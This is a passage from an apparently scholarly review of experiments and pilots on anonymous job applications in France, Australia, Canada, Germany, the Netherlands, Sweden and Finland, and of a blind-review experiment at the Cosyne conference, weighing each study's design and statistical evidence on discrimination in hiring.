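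This fits the simplest prediction from theory, that anonymity lowers the minority's interview rate wherever employers had been favouring the minority. It is also consistent with which firms signed up, since a firm that discriminates has little reason to let economists observe its recruitment, while one that is proud of its record might be happy to.

The researchers later gave more weight to self-selection among the firms. Their 2011 report said that the unrepresentativeness of the volunteers was not the reason for the result, or at least not the only one, and that not all of the firms were models of good practice where anonymity merely got in the way of a diversity policy. The summary of the 2015 article gave self-selection as one of two explanations. These statements are compatible, since a group of firms can be better disposed than average without being exemplary, but a reader of only the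 2011 report would have had more reason to expect the same harm from a compulsory scheme.

Self-selection is also an incomplete explanation, because it shows that the volunteers were giving minority candidates credit but not what the credit was for.

### Missing context

A recruiter might want to hire more people from immigrant families and interview them for that reason. Or the recruiter might use the name and address to interpret the rest of the résumé, as the previous section described. *Anonymous CVs don't work*, The Connexion's press report on the 2011 results, cites one of the researchers' examples, a recruiter who sees a foreign name and makes allowances for mistakes in French.

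If recruiters just wanted more minority employees, they should have favored minority candidates with and without résumé gaps, whereas if they were making allowances, they should have mainly favored those with gaps or other weaknesses. J-PAL reports that participating firms gave less weight to interrupted work histories and other negative signals when the candidate belonged to a minority. Such interruptions were also more common among minority candidates in the sample, which is necessary for the loss of context to create a gap between the groups.

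That supports the second motive, though it doesn't exclude the first. A recruiter who had already decided to interview a minority candidate would also overlook a gap in their employment, and in the data this would look much as if the recruiter had considered how hard it had been for them to find work. Knowing how well the hires performed would help distinguish the two motives. If gaps are less informative about minority candidates, those hired despite them should do as well as their colleagues. The 2011 report found that new employees passed their trial periods at similar rates whether the firm had used anonymous or named résumés. But this comparison covers all hires together, and too few of them were minority candidates with gaps to show which motive was at work.

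The distinction matters for judging whether the lost interviews were a harm. If the allowances were accurate, anonymity made recruiters worse at picking people, which hurt minority candidates. If they were a pure preference, anonymity stopped group membership from influencing the decision, as its advocates say it should, but that influence had favoured the disadvantaged. Some defenders of anonymous applications would accept that outcome as fair, though the legislators of 2006 hardly intended it.

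### How solid is the result?

The most serious rival explanation is that the trial changed the behaviour of the control group. Every participating employer knew that researchers were studying discrimination. Recruiters who got named résumés could respond by interviewing more minority candidates than usual, while recruiters who got anonymous ones could not. Anonymity would then look harmful only because the control firms were treating minority candidates better than they normally did. Control firms interviewed twice as many minority candidates as firms that refused to take part, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the same change in behaviour would also produce that gap.

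To test whether being observed had changed how control firms recruited, Behaghel and colleagues checked the firms' recruitment after the trial. A firm that had interviewed more minority candidates because it was being observed should have gone back to interviewing fewer. They found no indication of this and reject the idea of such a placebo effect outright. This is probably the most important check in the study, although it can't detect a firm whose habits changed permanently.

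The published estimate of 10.7 points is also imprecise. It is a difference between two differences, so it carries the sampling error of four separate interview rates. If the 1,268 applicants had been a simple random sample split evenly among the four groups, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to about 17 points. The real uncertainty is likely to be greater, because applicants for the same vacancy share a recruiter and the groups were not equal. The true effect seems unlikely to be zero, but it could be half the estimate or less.

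The choice of method can matter in a sample like this. When a survey reaches some kinds of applicants more often than others, analysts weight the answers to restore the original proportions, and a few heavily weighted people can then change the result. Analysts can also use job-offer fixed effects, which compare minority and other candidates only within the same vacancy, so that differences in the jobs the two groups applied for cannot explain the gap. But the data contain only about two applicants per vacancy, and vacancies with applicants from just one group cannot be used to measure the gap within a vacancy, which leaves much less usable data for this comparison.

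The evidence for an effect on hiring is weaker than the evidence for an effect on interviews. If firms hired about 3% of applicants, roughly the level in the male recruiters' figures, the sample would contain fewer than forty hires. Under the same simple assumptions as before, the margin of error would be about 3.8 points, slightly larger than the estimated effect of 3.7 points. The direction of the effect is plausible, since people who don't get an interview don't get the job, but the estimate of its size is unreliable.

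### The end of the policy

In 2011 the researchers advised against extending anonymous résumés to all firms. They suggested that employers address homophily directly, by making recruiters aware of it and by having a more diverse group choose whom to interview.

Anonymity did not make hiring harder for firms, so that was not the reason for this advice. Firms filled anonymous vacancies as often and as quickly as the others, held no more interviews, and were just as satisfied. They also did not switch from Pôle emploi to other sources of candidates. But Pôle emploi had blacked out the identifying details and arranged the appointments, and under a general rule somebody would have to do this for the two-thirds of hires that came from other sources.

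One objection to the advice is that the act would have bound every large firm, including those that refused the trial. J-PAL's *Modifier les CV pour lutter contre la discrimination à l'embauche* (2019) argues that compulsory anonymity might therefore give different results, since correspondence tests show that the average employer does discriminate. A 2016 report to the prime minister on public-sector hiring, which J-PAL quotes, also called for more evaluations.

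The trial's numbers give some reason to doubt that a compulsory rule would have helped minority candidates. If volunteer firms with named résumés interviewed 1 in 10 minority candidates, and this was twice the rate at firms that refused to take part, then the refusers interviewed about 1 in 20. Volunteers with anonymous résumés interviewed 1 in 22. If the refusers read anonymous résumés the same way the volunteers did, a compulsory rule would have left minority candidates' chances at those firms roughly unchanged, while reducing their interviews at the volunteer firms. The comparison is crude, because the refusers had different vacancies and may have had different applicants. Still, a compulsory rule would have had to clearly raise the minority interview rate at the refusing firms to make up for the interviews lost at the volunteer firms.

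J-PAL also mentions an alternative that nobody tried in France, reordering the résumé so that the recruiter learns of an applicant's minority background only after reading everything else. This would stop recruiters from rejecting a résumé at the name without reading the rest, and it would keep the context for anyone who wanted to use it. It would not stop a recruiter who reads to the end and then discriminates.

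In 2015 a working group commissioned by the prime minister considered what to do about the unenforced law. It cited the harm to minority candidates in the trial and the cost and difficulty of making applications anonymous. The labour minister presented the group's findings and announced that the government was abandoning the policy.

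## Other controlled experiments on blind evaluation

The French trial studied one set of volunteer firms, so its result might apply only to them. Other researchers have randomized anonymity among academic recruiters, public servants, conference reviewers and paid online participants. Several of these experiments have the same weakness as the French one, because the evaluators volunteered or knew someone was watching. But some measured things the French researchers could not, such as the later success of the people evaluators rejected.

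### Advantages that disappeared

In *Anonymous Job Applications of Fresh Ph.D. Economists*, Krause-Pilatus, Rinne and Zimmermann (2011) studied applications to a European economic research institute from people finishing doctorates in economics. They removed the name, gender, age, contact details and nationality from randomly chosen applications. Overall, anonymity was not associated with a higher or lower chance of an interview. Women were more likely than men to be invited when applications were not anonymized, but this difference disappeared with anonymized applications.

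Theory predicts this result for an employer that had been favouring women. However, the result comes from only one institute, in a market where every applicant has the same degree. Also, a gap that is statistically significant in one half of a sample and insignificant in the other has not necessarily disappeared, because the two gaps may not differ significantly from each other.

Krause-Pilatus and colleagues also found that recruiters weighted some professional signals differently when they didn't know who the applicant was. So anonymity can change who gets interviews even if the overall interview rate stays the same.

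The Australian government ran a much larger experiment with fictitious candidates. In *Going blind to see more clearly*, Hiscox, Oliver and colleagues (2017) asked more than 2,100 managers from 14 public agencies to read 16 two-page CVs for an executive-level job and shortlist five. They randomly divided the managers into three groups. The first group saw numbered CVs without names, the second saw the same CVs with eight women's and eight men's names, and the third saw them with the gender of every first name swapped, so that Gary Richards became Wendy Richards. Three candidates had names that suggested an Indian, Chinese or Middle Eastern background, and a ticked box identified a fourth as Indigenous.

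A woman's name made a CV 2.9% more likely to be shortlisted than the same CV without a name, and a man's name made it 3.2% less likely. Both differences were significant at the 1% level but tiny. Each shortlist had five places for 16 candidates, so the average chance was 31%. If the percentages are relative changes, as the wording implies, a woman's name raised that chance by less than one percentage point. Women would lose about one place in every 14 shortlists if names were hidden.

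The evidence on minority candidates is more limited than the headline result implies. On average, minority women were 8.6% more likely to make the shortlist when managers could identify them, and minority men were 5.8% more likely. But the difference was statistically significant for only one individual minority candidate, the Indigenous woman, who was 22.2% more likely to make the shortlist, and that estimate comes from a single CV.

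Hiscox and colleagues report large effects for some subgroups. Human resources managers were 41.4% more likely to shortlist minority women when they could identify them, and in one agency the figure for minority men was 55.4%. These figures deserve caution, because the most extreme of 14 agencies would look unusual even if the agencies differed only by chance.

The managers had volunteered, so self-selection was a concern here too. A separate survey found that their attitudes to diversity were typical of officers at their level, and excluding the few who might have guessed the trial's purpose didn't change the results. Neither check shows whether the managers would have been as generous when filling a real job. An earlier Australian correspondence test had pointed to discrimination against ethnic minorities in entry-level jobs, so the public service may already have differed from other employers.

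### The Canadian pilot

The Public Service Commission of Canada's *Anonymized Recruitment Pilot Project* tested anonymity on real applications in 2017. It covered 2,226 candidates in 27 hiring processes at 17 departments and agencies that had volunteered. Of these, 685 identified as members of a visible minority, the Canadian legal term for people who are neither white nor Indigenous. Two reviewers independently assessed every application. The commission randomly divided the applications in each process into four groups, so that both reviewers, only the first, only the second, or neither received an anonymized copy.

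The redaction went much further than in France. Trained staff removed names, addresses and citizenship, as well as universities, previous employers, languages, publications and most place names. They left gender in because French grammar reveals it. For example, a male graduate writes "diplômé" and a female graduate writes "diplômée". Officials explained in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates' *Evidence* (2018) that deleting the final "e" would itself reveal what was missing.

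| Share of applications that passed the first screening | Ordinary | Anonymized |
|---|---|---|
| Visible minorities | 47.3% | 46.0% |
| All other candidates | 48.7% | 42.0% |

The Public Service Commission of Canada's *Release of report on Name-Blind Recruitment Pilot Project* (2018) announced that anonymity had no effect on decisions about visible minorities and significantly reduced the number of other candidates who got through. The data are only weak evidence that anonymity affected the two groups differently, and it may have reduced both groups' chances equally. If all 4,452 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of 4 for minorities, and from a loss of 10 to a loss of 3 for everyone else. The difference between the two effects is 5.4 points in favour of minorities, with an interval from about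 −1 to 12.

Officials told the parliamentary committee that they had no real explanation for the drop. Jeffrey Reitz, Rupa Banerjee and Philip Oreopoulos, who study discrimination in Canadian hiring, argued in the magazine Policy Options that the redaction had probably removed information that reviewers needed. If so, and if minorities did lose less, something must have offset part of their loss. Some reviewers may previously have discriminated against them, or discounted foreign universities and employers, which the redaction hid.

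Another possible explanation is that each reviewer read both ordinary and anonymized applications for the same job, so those full of deletions may have looked thin beside the complete ones. That disadvantage would disappear if every application were anonymized. The French researchers avoided the problem by anonymizing whole batches.

Reviewers also favoured people who had already worked for the federal government, even when employers' names were removed. With ordinary applications, these candidates passed 54.8% of the time, compared with 43.2% for others. With anonymized applications, the rates were 48.7% and 39.1%. Either these candidates' descriptions of their work revealed their federal experience, or they were better qualified.

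The minister in charge wrote that the project "did not uncover bias". Reitz, Banerjee and Oreopoulos objected that it could hardly have uncovered any, since the departments had volunteered and the managers knew that researchers would compare their decisions with blind ones. They are right. A 1.4-point gap between real groups of applicants isn't evidence for or against discrimination, because the groups' qualifications may differ.

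### Why named and blind scores differ

*What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025) tested whether hiding names makes evaluators worse at picking good work. It used scientific papers, which can collect citations even if a conference rejects them, whereas an employer rarely finds out how good its rejected applicants would have been.

The first experiment took place in late 2019 at Cosyne, an annual computational neuroscience conference. Reviewers read a two-page summary of each paper and score it from 1 to 10, and the conference accepts the papers with the highest scores. Uchida randomly assigned 245 reviewers to see authors' names or not, then randomly assigned each of 657 submissions to two reviewers who saw the names and two who did not. Reviewers knew that the conference was using both named and blind review that year, but not that they were in an experiment.

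Students scored 0.53 points below more senior applicants when reviewers saw names and 0.18 points below when they didn't (p = 0.07 for the reduction, corrected for testing several traits). The gap between applicants from the top 20 universities and those from lower-ranked ones fell from 0.79 to 0.54 points (corrected p = 0.18). The estimates for gender were too noisy to show an effect in either direction. Reviewers can use career stage and university rank in the same ways as protected attributes, though neither is usually considered one.

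The change in scores was large enough to affect who was accepted. The conference accepted about 60% of submissions. If named scores alone had decided acceptance, students would have been 12 percentage points less likely to be accepted than comparable senior applicants. With blind scores alone, they would have been only 1 point less likely. The 11-point difference has a standard error of 5 points.

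However, reviewers disagree a lot whether or not they see names. Moving from named to blind scores would have replaced about 30% of the accepted papers, but Uchida attributes roughly 25 of those 30 percentage points to the quirks of individual reviewers. For most authors, the choice of reviewer mattered far more than blinding.

Five years later, blind scores predicted citations and publication about as well as named ones. Papers averaged 26 citations, and Uchida can generally rule out that blind selection lowered the average for accepted papers by more than about five. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, but if other scientists also favour famous universities, that bias should have made the named scores look more predictive. Leakage doesn't seem to explain the result, since the results were similar for the 83% of submissions that reviewers could not have found online.

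Uchida ran a second experiment at the same conference in late 2024 to find out why reviewers had marked students down. By then Cosyne had switched to blind review. After finishing their blind reviews, reviewers did two more with the names visible. They predicted each paper's citations and whether it would be published. For the named papers, they also judged how engaging the talk would be and how much it would benefit the author and the conference.

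Uchida uses these answers to split the score gap between two groups of authors whose submissions have the same content:

$$\text{gap} = \delta_1\,\Delta Q + \delta_1\,\Delta(\hat{Q} - Q) + \delta_2\,\Delta\hat{A} + \text{residual}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the groups, $Q$ is a paper's actual quality, $\hat{Q}$ is the quality reviewers expect, and $\hat{A}$ is how well they expect the paper to serve other aims, such as a lively talk. The $\delta$ terms are the weights reviewers give these expectations. The first term is accurate statistical discrimination, the second is the effect of mistaken beliefs, and the residual includes taste-based discrimination.

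Uchida uses the blind scores to measure a paper's content. A single score is a poor measure because two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (the correlation between their scores was 0.23). Uchida corrects for this by using one blind reviewer's score to predict the other's.

With content held constant, students scored 0.28 points lower under named review, and actual differences in quality explained essentially none of that gap. Reviewers expected student papers to get about five fewer citations than comparable papers by senior authors, when the real difference was about half a citation. But one more expected citation raised a score by only about 0.01 points, so this mistake lowered students' scores by roughly 0.05 points. Most of the gap came from considerations other than citations, especially the expectation that students would give less engaging talks. Uchida didn't measure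 the talks, so the reviewers may have been right about them.

Beliefs explained little of the gap between universities, and Uchida suggests that reviewers simply preferred prestigious ones. This conclusion is shakier. After accounting for content, the gap was 0.19 points with a standard error of 0.18, so there may be no gap to explain. The whole calculation also assumes that reviewers in 2024 formed their beliefs the same way as those in 2019.

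In *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (VoxEU, 2025), Uchida argues that these mechanisms can offset one another. Hiding a name removes a clue that reviewers may use well, but may also misread or use to act on a preference. That would explain how blinding let in more students without lowering the quality of the accepted papers.

### What a blind rejection does to applicants

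In their online labour market, Boring and colleagues measured how hiding gender and age affects people's willingness to apply. They also measured what happens after a rejection, which most studies of blind hiring ignore.

The analysis covered the choices of 1,217 recruiters and 2,488 candidates, all paid participants in the United States. Candidates took a ten-question coding test and then chose between applying, which paid $1 if a recruiter would hire them, and a sure payment that rose from 5 cents to $1.25. The highest sure payment a candidate would give up to apply measured their willingness to apply. Every candidate made these choices with both kinds of résumé, in random order.

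When résumés showed gender and age, women's willingness to apply was 0.21 standard deviations below men's. Hiding these details narrowed that gap by 0.06 standard deviations (standard error 0.02). The effect for people aged 45 and over was half as large and not statistically significant. The result for women depends on comparing the same person's two choices, and someone who sees both résumés in a row may pay more attention to the missing lines than an ordinary applicant would. A comparison of different people's first choices found no clear effect, but it had only a 13% chance of detecting an effect this small.

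Women also overestimated the benefit of hiding their details, expecting it to raise their chance of being hired by about 5 percentage points when the actual gain was about 2. Women scored slightly lower on the test on average, which gave recruiters a financial incentive to mark them down, but recruiters did so by less than that incentive justified.

Every candidate then learned that a recruiter had turned them down. This was true, because recruiters had faced some choices in which even the best candidate wasn't worth hiring. The researchers randomly decided whether the rejection was for the résumé that showed gender and age or the one that didn't. The table shows how much candidates' willingness to apply again fell, in standard deviations.

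| Candidates | Rejected with details visible | Rejected with details hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Men | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Aged 45 and over | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Under 45 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

A blind rejection discouraged women about twice as much as an ordinary one (a difference of 0.17, with a standard error of 0.04). The kind of rejection made no difference for men. Boring and colleagues think a woman can attribute a rejection to discrimination if her gender was visible, but is more likely to conclude that she isn't good enough if it was hidden. Candidates did lower their opinion of their own qualifications more after a blind rejection, although they also reported less disappointment.

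In a real labour market, a rejection might sometimes be useful information about an applicant's ability. Here everyone was rejected regardless of their test score, so the rejection gave no one a reason to think less of their own ability.

The discouragement may cancel the original benefit. Before any rejection, the gender gap in willingness to apply was 0.21 with visible details and 0.15 with hidden ones. It was 0.18 among people considering another ordinary application after an ordinary rejection, and 0.27 among those considering another blind application after a blind rejection. These last two figures are imprecise and come from different people, so it isn't certain that the gap became larger for blind applications than for ordinary ones.

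Boring and colleagues also simulated who would get hired. When there were jobs for only about one candidate in eight, women made up 36% of hires under blind applications and 33% under ordinary ones. After a rejection, the gap was wider, at 37% and 30%. But the simulation groups people by whether their next application is blind, regardless of whether the rejected one was, so it doesn't show what would happen in a market that was blind from the start.

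Jobseekers outside the laboratory use anonymity when they can. Boring and colleagues examined 1.3 million applications from 2014 and 2015 on a French service that let applicants choose whether recruiters saw their names. Only about 20% agreed to reveal them, though some of the others may not have bothered to give permission. Women were about 2 percentage points more likely than men to reveal their names, so the preference for blinding in the coding experiment may not carry over to all jobs.

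### Fictitious, online and real decisions

Fictitious applications are best for isolating the effect of a name. The Australian managers read identical CVs, so only the names and the ticked box could have caused the differences between the groups. But using identical CVs also meant that the experiment could miss much of the harm from lost context, since minority applicants' real CVs may contain more career gaps. Choosing a fictitious applicant also has little consequence for a manager, since nobody has to work with the person afterwards.

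Online experiments give researchers information that employers almost never have. Boring and colleagues knew how well every candidate had done on the test, including those who would not have applied. They could also tell every candidate that they had been rejected and randomize whether the rejection was blind, which an employer could not decently do. But the résumés had only a few lines and the recruiters never met anyone, so proxies and a dislike of working with someone had little chance to affect decisions. Applicants could earn at most a dollar by applying, so the direction of their reactions probably carries over to real jobs better than the size does.

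Real applications contain all the proxies and context that the other designs leave out, but the Canadian figures cover only reviewers' initial judgments. When reviewers disagreed or rejected someone, managers reviewed the application again together, and the published rates exclude those later decisions. The Cosyne scores did determine who got in, but a conference that accepts most submissions is less competitive than a job with a hundred applicants.

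Reitz, Banerjee and Oreopoulos propose a design that would combine some of these strengths. Researchers would first send fictitious applications to find an organization that clearly discriminates, and then test there whether hiding names changes who gets interviewed and hired. This would address the main weakness of the French, Australian and Canadian experiments, which may have had little discrimination to remove. It would be difficult to get an employer to take part after telling it that the first test had found discrimination.

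## Pilots with comparison groups but no full randomization

Neither Germany's pilot of anonymous applications nor an experiment in the Dutch city of Nijmegen was a randomized trial, though people often cite them as such. In Germany, researchers compared anonymous applications with whatever ordinary ones the employers could supply. In Nijmegen, officials decided which departments would recruit anonymously. Bøg and Kranendonk (2011), in *Labor Market Discrimination of Minorities?*, stress that the Nijmegen assignment was not random, but they also invoke random assignment when deriving their estimates, which may have added to the confusion.

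In the pilots in The Hague, Gothenburg and Helsinki, the employers, departments or years being compared may have differed for reasons unrelated to anonymity. But these pilots covered real applicants for real jobs, and in several of them the managers who picked interviewees had no say in whether to take part. They can therefore help show whether the harm in the French trial came from relying on volunteers.

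### Choosing a comparison group

The German pilot began in November 2010, after a correspondence test had found that applicants with Turkish-sounding names were 14 percentage points less likely to get an interview. Eight organizations volunteered: four international companies, a medium-sized firm and three public administrations. For twelve months they anonymized applications for certain jobs, from apprenticeships to management posts. They hid names, contact details, gender, nationality, date and place of birth, disability, marital status and photographs. They showed the length of each past job but not its dates.

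Krause and colleagues had data on nine hiring processes, two of which had no control group. For most of the others, the employers supplied records from an earlier year, another region or a similar vacancy for comparison. One employer had a second team of recruiters review the same applications, but this team knew its decisions wouldn't count. Another invited 93% of its anonymous applicants, which left few rejections to study.

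The largest application process shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. The employer received 809 anonymous applications in 2011, from people whose average age was 20, and interviewed about a third of the applicants. Krause and colleagues compared them first with 1,357 people who had applied for the same vacancy in 2010, and then with 129 who had applied earlier in 2011, before the employer started anonymizing applications. The table gives the estimated effect of anonymity on the chance of an interview, in percentage points.

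| Applicants | Compared with 2010 | Compared with early 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Men without a migration background | +11.2 | +0.5 |
| Women without a migration background | +2.6 | −14.4 |
| Men with a migration background | +30.5 | −4.6 |

In the first comparison, migrants gained a lot and women were unaffected. In the second, women lost 14 points, with no detectable effect on migrants. Krause and colleagues suggest that anonymity ended discrimination against migrants and affirmative action for women.

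However, fewer people applied in 2011 than in 2010, which may have raised everyone's chance of an interview. Comparing each group's change with that of native men is therefore more informative. The two comparisons roughly agree for women, who lost about 9 points relative to men in the first and 15 in the second, although only the first change is statistically significant. Migrants gained 19 points in one comparison and lost 5 in the other, and neither change is significant. Only about 24 of the 809 anonymous applicants had a migration background, as did about nine of the 129 early ones.

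The same adjustment undermines another of Krause and colleagues' interpretations. In a process with 593 anonymous applications, migrants' chance of an interview was 10 percentage points lower than in an earlier round and 20 points lower than in another region. They read this as a possible end to affirmative action. But natives' chances were lower too. Relative to natives, migrants lost 1 point compared with the earlier round and gained 7 compared with the other region. In that region, where recruiters saw names, migrants were 12 points less likely to get an interview than comparable natives, which doesn't look like affirmative action.

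Krause and colleagues conclude that the effect of anonymity depends on how the employer treated each group beforehand. This is plausible, and theory predicts it, but the pilot can't test it because they inferred each employer's prior treatment of each group from the same comparison they used to estimate the effect. They also acknowledge that the control data were poor. Their more solid finding is that in most of the nine processes, neither gender nor migration background predicted invitations when recruiters couldn't see them.

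The Hague compared its own recruitment before and after it began anonymizing applications in January 2016. This avoids comparing different employers, but any difference could also reflect other changes over that time. Cuperus (2017) reanalysed the first six months in *Anonymous job applications in the Netherlands* and points out that the data can't show a causal effect without a control group. The city advertised 36 mid-level and senior jobs in the first half of 2015 and 57 in the same period of 2016, and Cuperus thinks changes in the mix of jobs may explain part of the change in who applied.

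Lieselotte Blommaert and Marcel Coenders followed the city's recruitment for longer, from 2015 to 2018, and studied more than 7,000 applications. According to Radboud University's *More objective application procedures ensure greater equality in selection*, before the change, applicants without a migration background were twice as likely to get an interview as those with one, and three times as likely as applicants with a Turkish, Moroccan, Surinamese or Antillean background. After the change, they were 1 to 1.5 times as likely.

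A Dutch correspondence test gives some idea of how much of this fall could be due to hiding names. DutchNews.nl's *The Hague city council to introduce anonymous job applications* (2016) reports that employers in that test invited 34% of applicants with Dutch names and 19% of those with Moroccan names, a ratio of 1.8. Removing a name effect of that size would reduce a threefold gap to a ratio of about 1.7. The gap actually fell somewhat further, so either names mattered more in The Hague or something else also changed.

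### Comparing departments and districts

Nijmegen compared departments of its city administration over the same six months, from August 2006 to the end of January 2007. Officials put three of the seven departments in the anonymous group and four in the ordinary group, aiming for a similar number of employees and a similar share of non-Western immigrants in each. Staff whited out names, email addresses, birthplaces, countries of origin and nationalities on applications to the anonymous group. There were 1,200 applicants for 37 vacancies. Bøg and Kranendonk counted applicants as minority if a team of three judged their surnames to sound non-Western.

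In the ordinary departments, 16% of majority applicants and 9% of minority applicants got an interview. In the anonymous departments, the rates were 10% and 9%. The gap nearly disappeared, but mainly because the interview rate for majority applicants was lower. Nine minority applicants got an interview in each group of departments.

Interviews were probably harder for everyone to get in the anonymous departments, which had more applicants and made only 20 job offers, compared with 36 in the ordinary ones. That may be why anonymity seems to have hurt the majority without helping anyone. It is fairer to compare shares. Minority candidates made up 19% of applicants and 12% of interviewees in the ordinary departments, and 15% of applicants and 14% of interviewees in the anonymous ones.

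The evidence that recruiters favoured majority applicants is stronger than the evidence that anonymity stopped them. Bøg and Kranendonk estimate that majority applicants in the ordinary departments had an advantage of 8.7 points (standard error 3.0) over similar minority applicants for the same vacancy. They estimate that this advantage was 5.6 points smaller in the anonymous departments, but the standard error is 4.0, so the true difference could be zero. They also have no data from before the experiment, so the anonymous departments may already have been fairer.

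The city repeated the experiment from May 2007 with the two groups swapped. The departments that had been anonymous in the first round could now see names, and still showed no overall gap. The other departments had shown a gap when they could see names, but showed no significant gap when they could not. Perhaps only these departments had discriminated, and anonymity stopped them.

Bøg and Kranendonk offer a different explanation. By the second round, recruiters knew that the city would judge them by comparing overall interview rates, and many were sceptical of anonymous applications. They could make a permanent scheme look unnecessary by inviting equal shares of each group overall. The majority still had an advantage of about 11 points in jobs requiring a middle level of education and 25 points in those requiring a high level, but none in the rest. This fits their explanation, but dividing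 a small sample by type of job can also produce such a pattern by chance.

*‘Anonymous job applications don’t work’* (DutchNews.nl, 2008) reports that the staffing agency Manpower had 761 applications for consultant and branch manager jobs examined twice, once with personal details and once without, and found that they fared about the same. Almost half of the 96 minority applicants were rejected for lack of experience, compared with 26% of native Dutch applicants, a kind of gap that hiding names doesn't change.

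Gothenburg's pilot ran from October 2004 to June 2006 and had more than twice as many minority applicants as Nijmegen's first experiment. Two city districts volunteered to recruit anonymously, and a third, Gunnared, served as the comparison. Gunnared's personnel office was sceptical because it thought anonymity would hinder its efforts to hire a more diverse staff. Åslund and Nordström Skans (2007), in *Do anonymous job application procedures level the playing field?*, collected 3,529 applications for 109 openings and recorded how well each applicant's education and experience matched the advertisement.

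In Gunnared, women were 6 percentage points less likely to get an interview than similarly qualified men applying for the same job. People of non-Western origin were 9 points less likely to get one than people of Swedish origin. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero in the districts that used anonymous applications. Åslund and Nordström Skans estimate that anonymity raised the chance of an interview by about 8 points for each group.

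They call their method difference in differences, but it compares gaps between districts, not changes over time. As in Nijmegen, the districts that used anonymous applications may have been fairer to begin with. Their best argument against this is that personnel offices volunteered for the pilot, not the managers who chose the interviewees. The managers don't seem to have been enthusiastic, since 60% of them had a negative view of anonymous applications after the pilot, compared with 20% in Gunnared.

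The result for women is robust to different assumptions, but the result for immigrants is less so. Åslund and Nordström Skans weighted Gunnared's jobs to match the mix of jobs in the other districts. Without these weights, the gain for non-Western applicants falls from 8 points to 4 and is no longer significant. The gain was concentrated among women and among people educated in Sweden. Applicants weren't allowed to name their university, so someone with a degree from a prestigious foreign university could not get credit for it.

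### From interview to job offer

It is harder to tell whether the extra interviews led to jobs, because there were few hires.

In Nijmegen's ordinary departments, 7.4% of majority applicants and 3.9% of minority applicants got a job offer. In the anonymous departments, about 3% of each group did. The ordinary departments' gap is not statistically significant, and Bøg and Kranendonk conclude that discrimination in interviews did not carry over to offers. But the majority's relative advantage in these departments was about as large for offers as for interviews. Only four minority applicants there got an offer, which is too few to clearly show either discrimination or equal treatment.

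Åslund and Nordström Skans estimate that anonymity in Gothenburg raised women's chance of a job offer by 6.5 percentage points, a large effect given that only about 5% of all applicants got one. They found no gain for applicants of non-Western origin. Managers may have rejected these applicants after meeting them, as critics of anonymous applications would expect. But there were only 167 offers, and the confidence interval for non-Western applicants includes a gain of more than 3 percentage points.

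Blommaert and Coenders report in *The effects of and support for anonymous job application procedures* that minority applicants' hiring rates also improved in The Hague. The improvement over 2015 was significant for 2016 but not for 2017. According to DutchNews.nl, the research firm Motivaction said it was hard to tell whether anonymity explained why more minority candidates in the pilot succeeded at interview.

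The strongest claim that anonymity led to more minority hires comes from Helsinki. From February to December 2020, the city anonymized recruitment for 13 job titles, including administrative assistants, youth workers and planners. Managers got summaries of each applicant's experience and degrees, along with a motivation letter. The summaries left out names, addresses, ages, language skills and schools.

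In *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, Kanninen, Kiviholma and Virkola used difference in differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. They asked whether the gap between applicants with foreign-sounding and Finnish-sounding names changed more in these 13 job titles than in the city's other jobs. The city had planned to randomize openings within the 13 titles but dropped the plan because there were fewer openings than expected and the draw was producing unbalanced groups. The paper is inconsistent about which group was too small.

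Applicants with foreign-sounding first names gained 4.9 percentage points in their chance of an interview relative to other applicants (significant only at the 10% level). They gained 7.2 points in their chance of being hired (standard error 1.5). When Kanninen and colleagues defined the group by native language, surname or other combinations of names, the hiring gain was between 2.6 and 4.6 points.

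The main estimate is larger for hires than for interviews, which is surprising because anonymity ended once managers had chosen whom to interview. Missing data may explain part of this. The city often failed to record who got the job, and this became more common for the anonymized job titles during the pilot. Recorded hires in those jobs fell from 4.3% of applicants to 2.2%, while the rate in other jobs fell only from 5.4% to 4.9%.

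Before the pilot, 5.0% of Finnish-named applicants for these titles were hired, compared with 0.7% of foreign-named applicants (about one person). If both rates had halved, the gap would have narrowed by about 2 points even if managers treated the two groups as before. More applicants per job would have a similar effect, and the number of applicants did increase.

The share of foreign-named people among recorded hires is less vulnerable to this problem. It rose by about 15 percentage points when each hire counts equally (standard error 6) and by 8 points when each opening counts equally (standard error 6). Foreign-named applicants probably got more jobs, but the pilot had only 62 recorded hires, so the size of the gain is very uncertain.

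Kanninen and colleagues could verify that recruitment was anonymous for only 44 of the 99 openings. They still counted all 99 as treated, which keeps managers' choices about whether to comply from biasing the comparison. If only those 44 were anonymous and anonymity caused the whole estimated 7.2-point rise in foreign-named applicants' chance of being hired, the rise in those openings must have been about 16 points. That is hard to believe for jobs that hired about 4% of applicants before the pilot, and it is another reason to think the estimate is too high.

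Kanninen and colleagues found no sign that anonymity led to worse hires. Over roughly their first year, people hired in the anonymized job titles earned an estimated €219 more, on a base of about €24,000, and worked about as many months. The earnings estimate is imprecise, and a difference of about 10% in either direction is possible.

Advertising the jobs as anonymous also attracted about six more applicants per opening. Women's share of applicants rose by about 6 percentage points, while the share with foreign-sounding names, the group the city most wanted to help, fell slightly. Neither change in share is significant at the 5% level.

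### Standard forms and manual blanking

An employer can anonymize applications by blacking out details on ordinary résumés or by having applicants fill in a form that omits them. The organizations in the German pilot most often blacked out details, which they found slow and error-prone. Krause and colleagues report that standard forms were very efficient once developed and made applicants easier to compare. Gothenburg first let each district choose its own method, but having staff convert applications by hand was much too inefficient, so the city switched to a form. In Helsinki, personnel staff anonymized applications by hand, and a lack of staff time may be one reason so few openings were verifiably anonymous.

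There is also some evidence that forms help minority applicants more than blanking out details does. Blommaert and Coenders found that minority applicants in The Hague were more likely to get an interview when the city used forms, especially if they belonged to the largest non-Western groups. But the city introduced forms later, so the difference may partly reflect managers becoming more used to anonymous recruitment. Krause and colleagues found no systematic difference between methods in Germany, though one would have been hard to detect across nine very different hiring processes.

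Forms may reduce leakage because they can restrict applicants to a few fixed questions, while a person blanking out a résumé has to notice every clue in it. Still, about 11% of Gothenburg's anonymous forms named a place of education, although the instructions forbade this. When Åslund and Nordström Skans dropped applications with identifying information, the estimated gain in interviews rose to 12 points for women and nearly 11 for non-Western applicants, as one would expect if leaks had weakened the effect.

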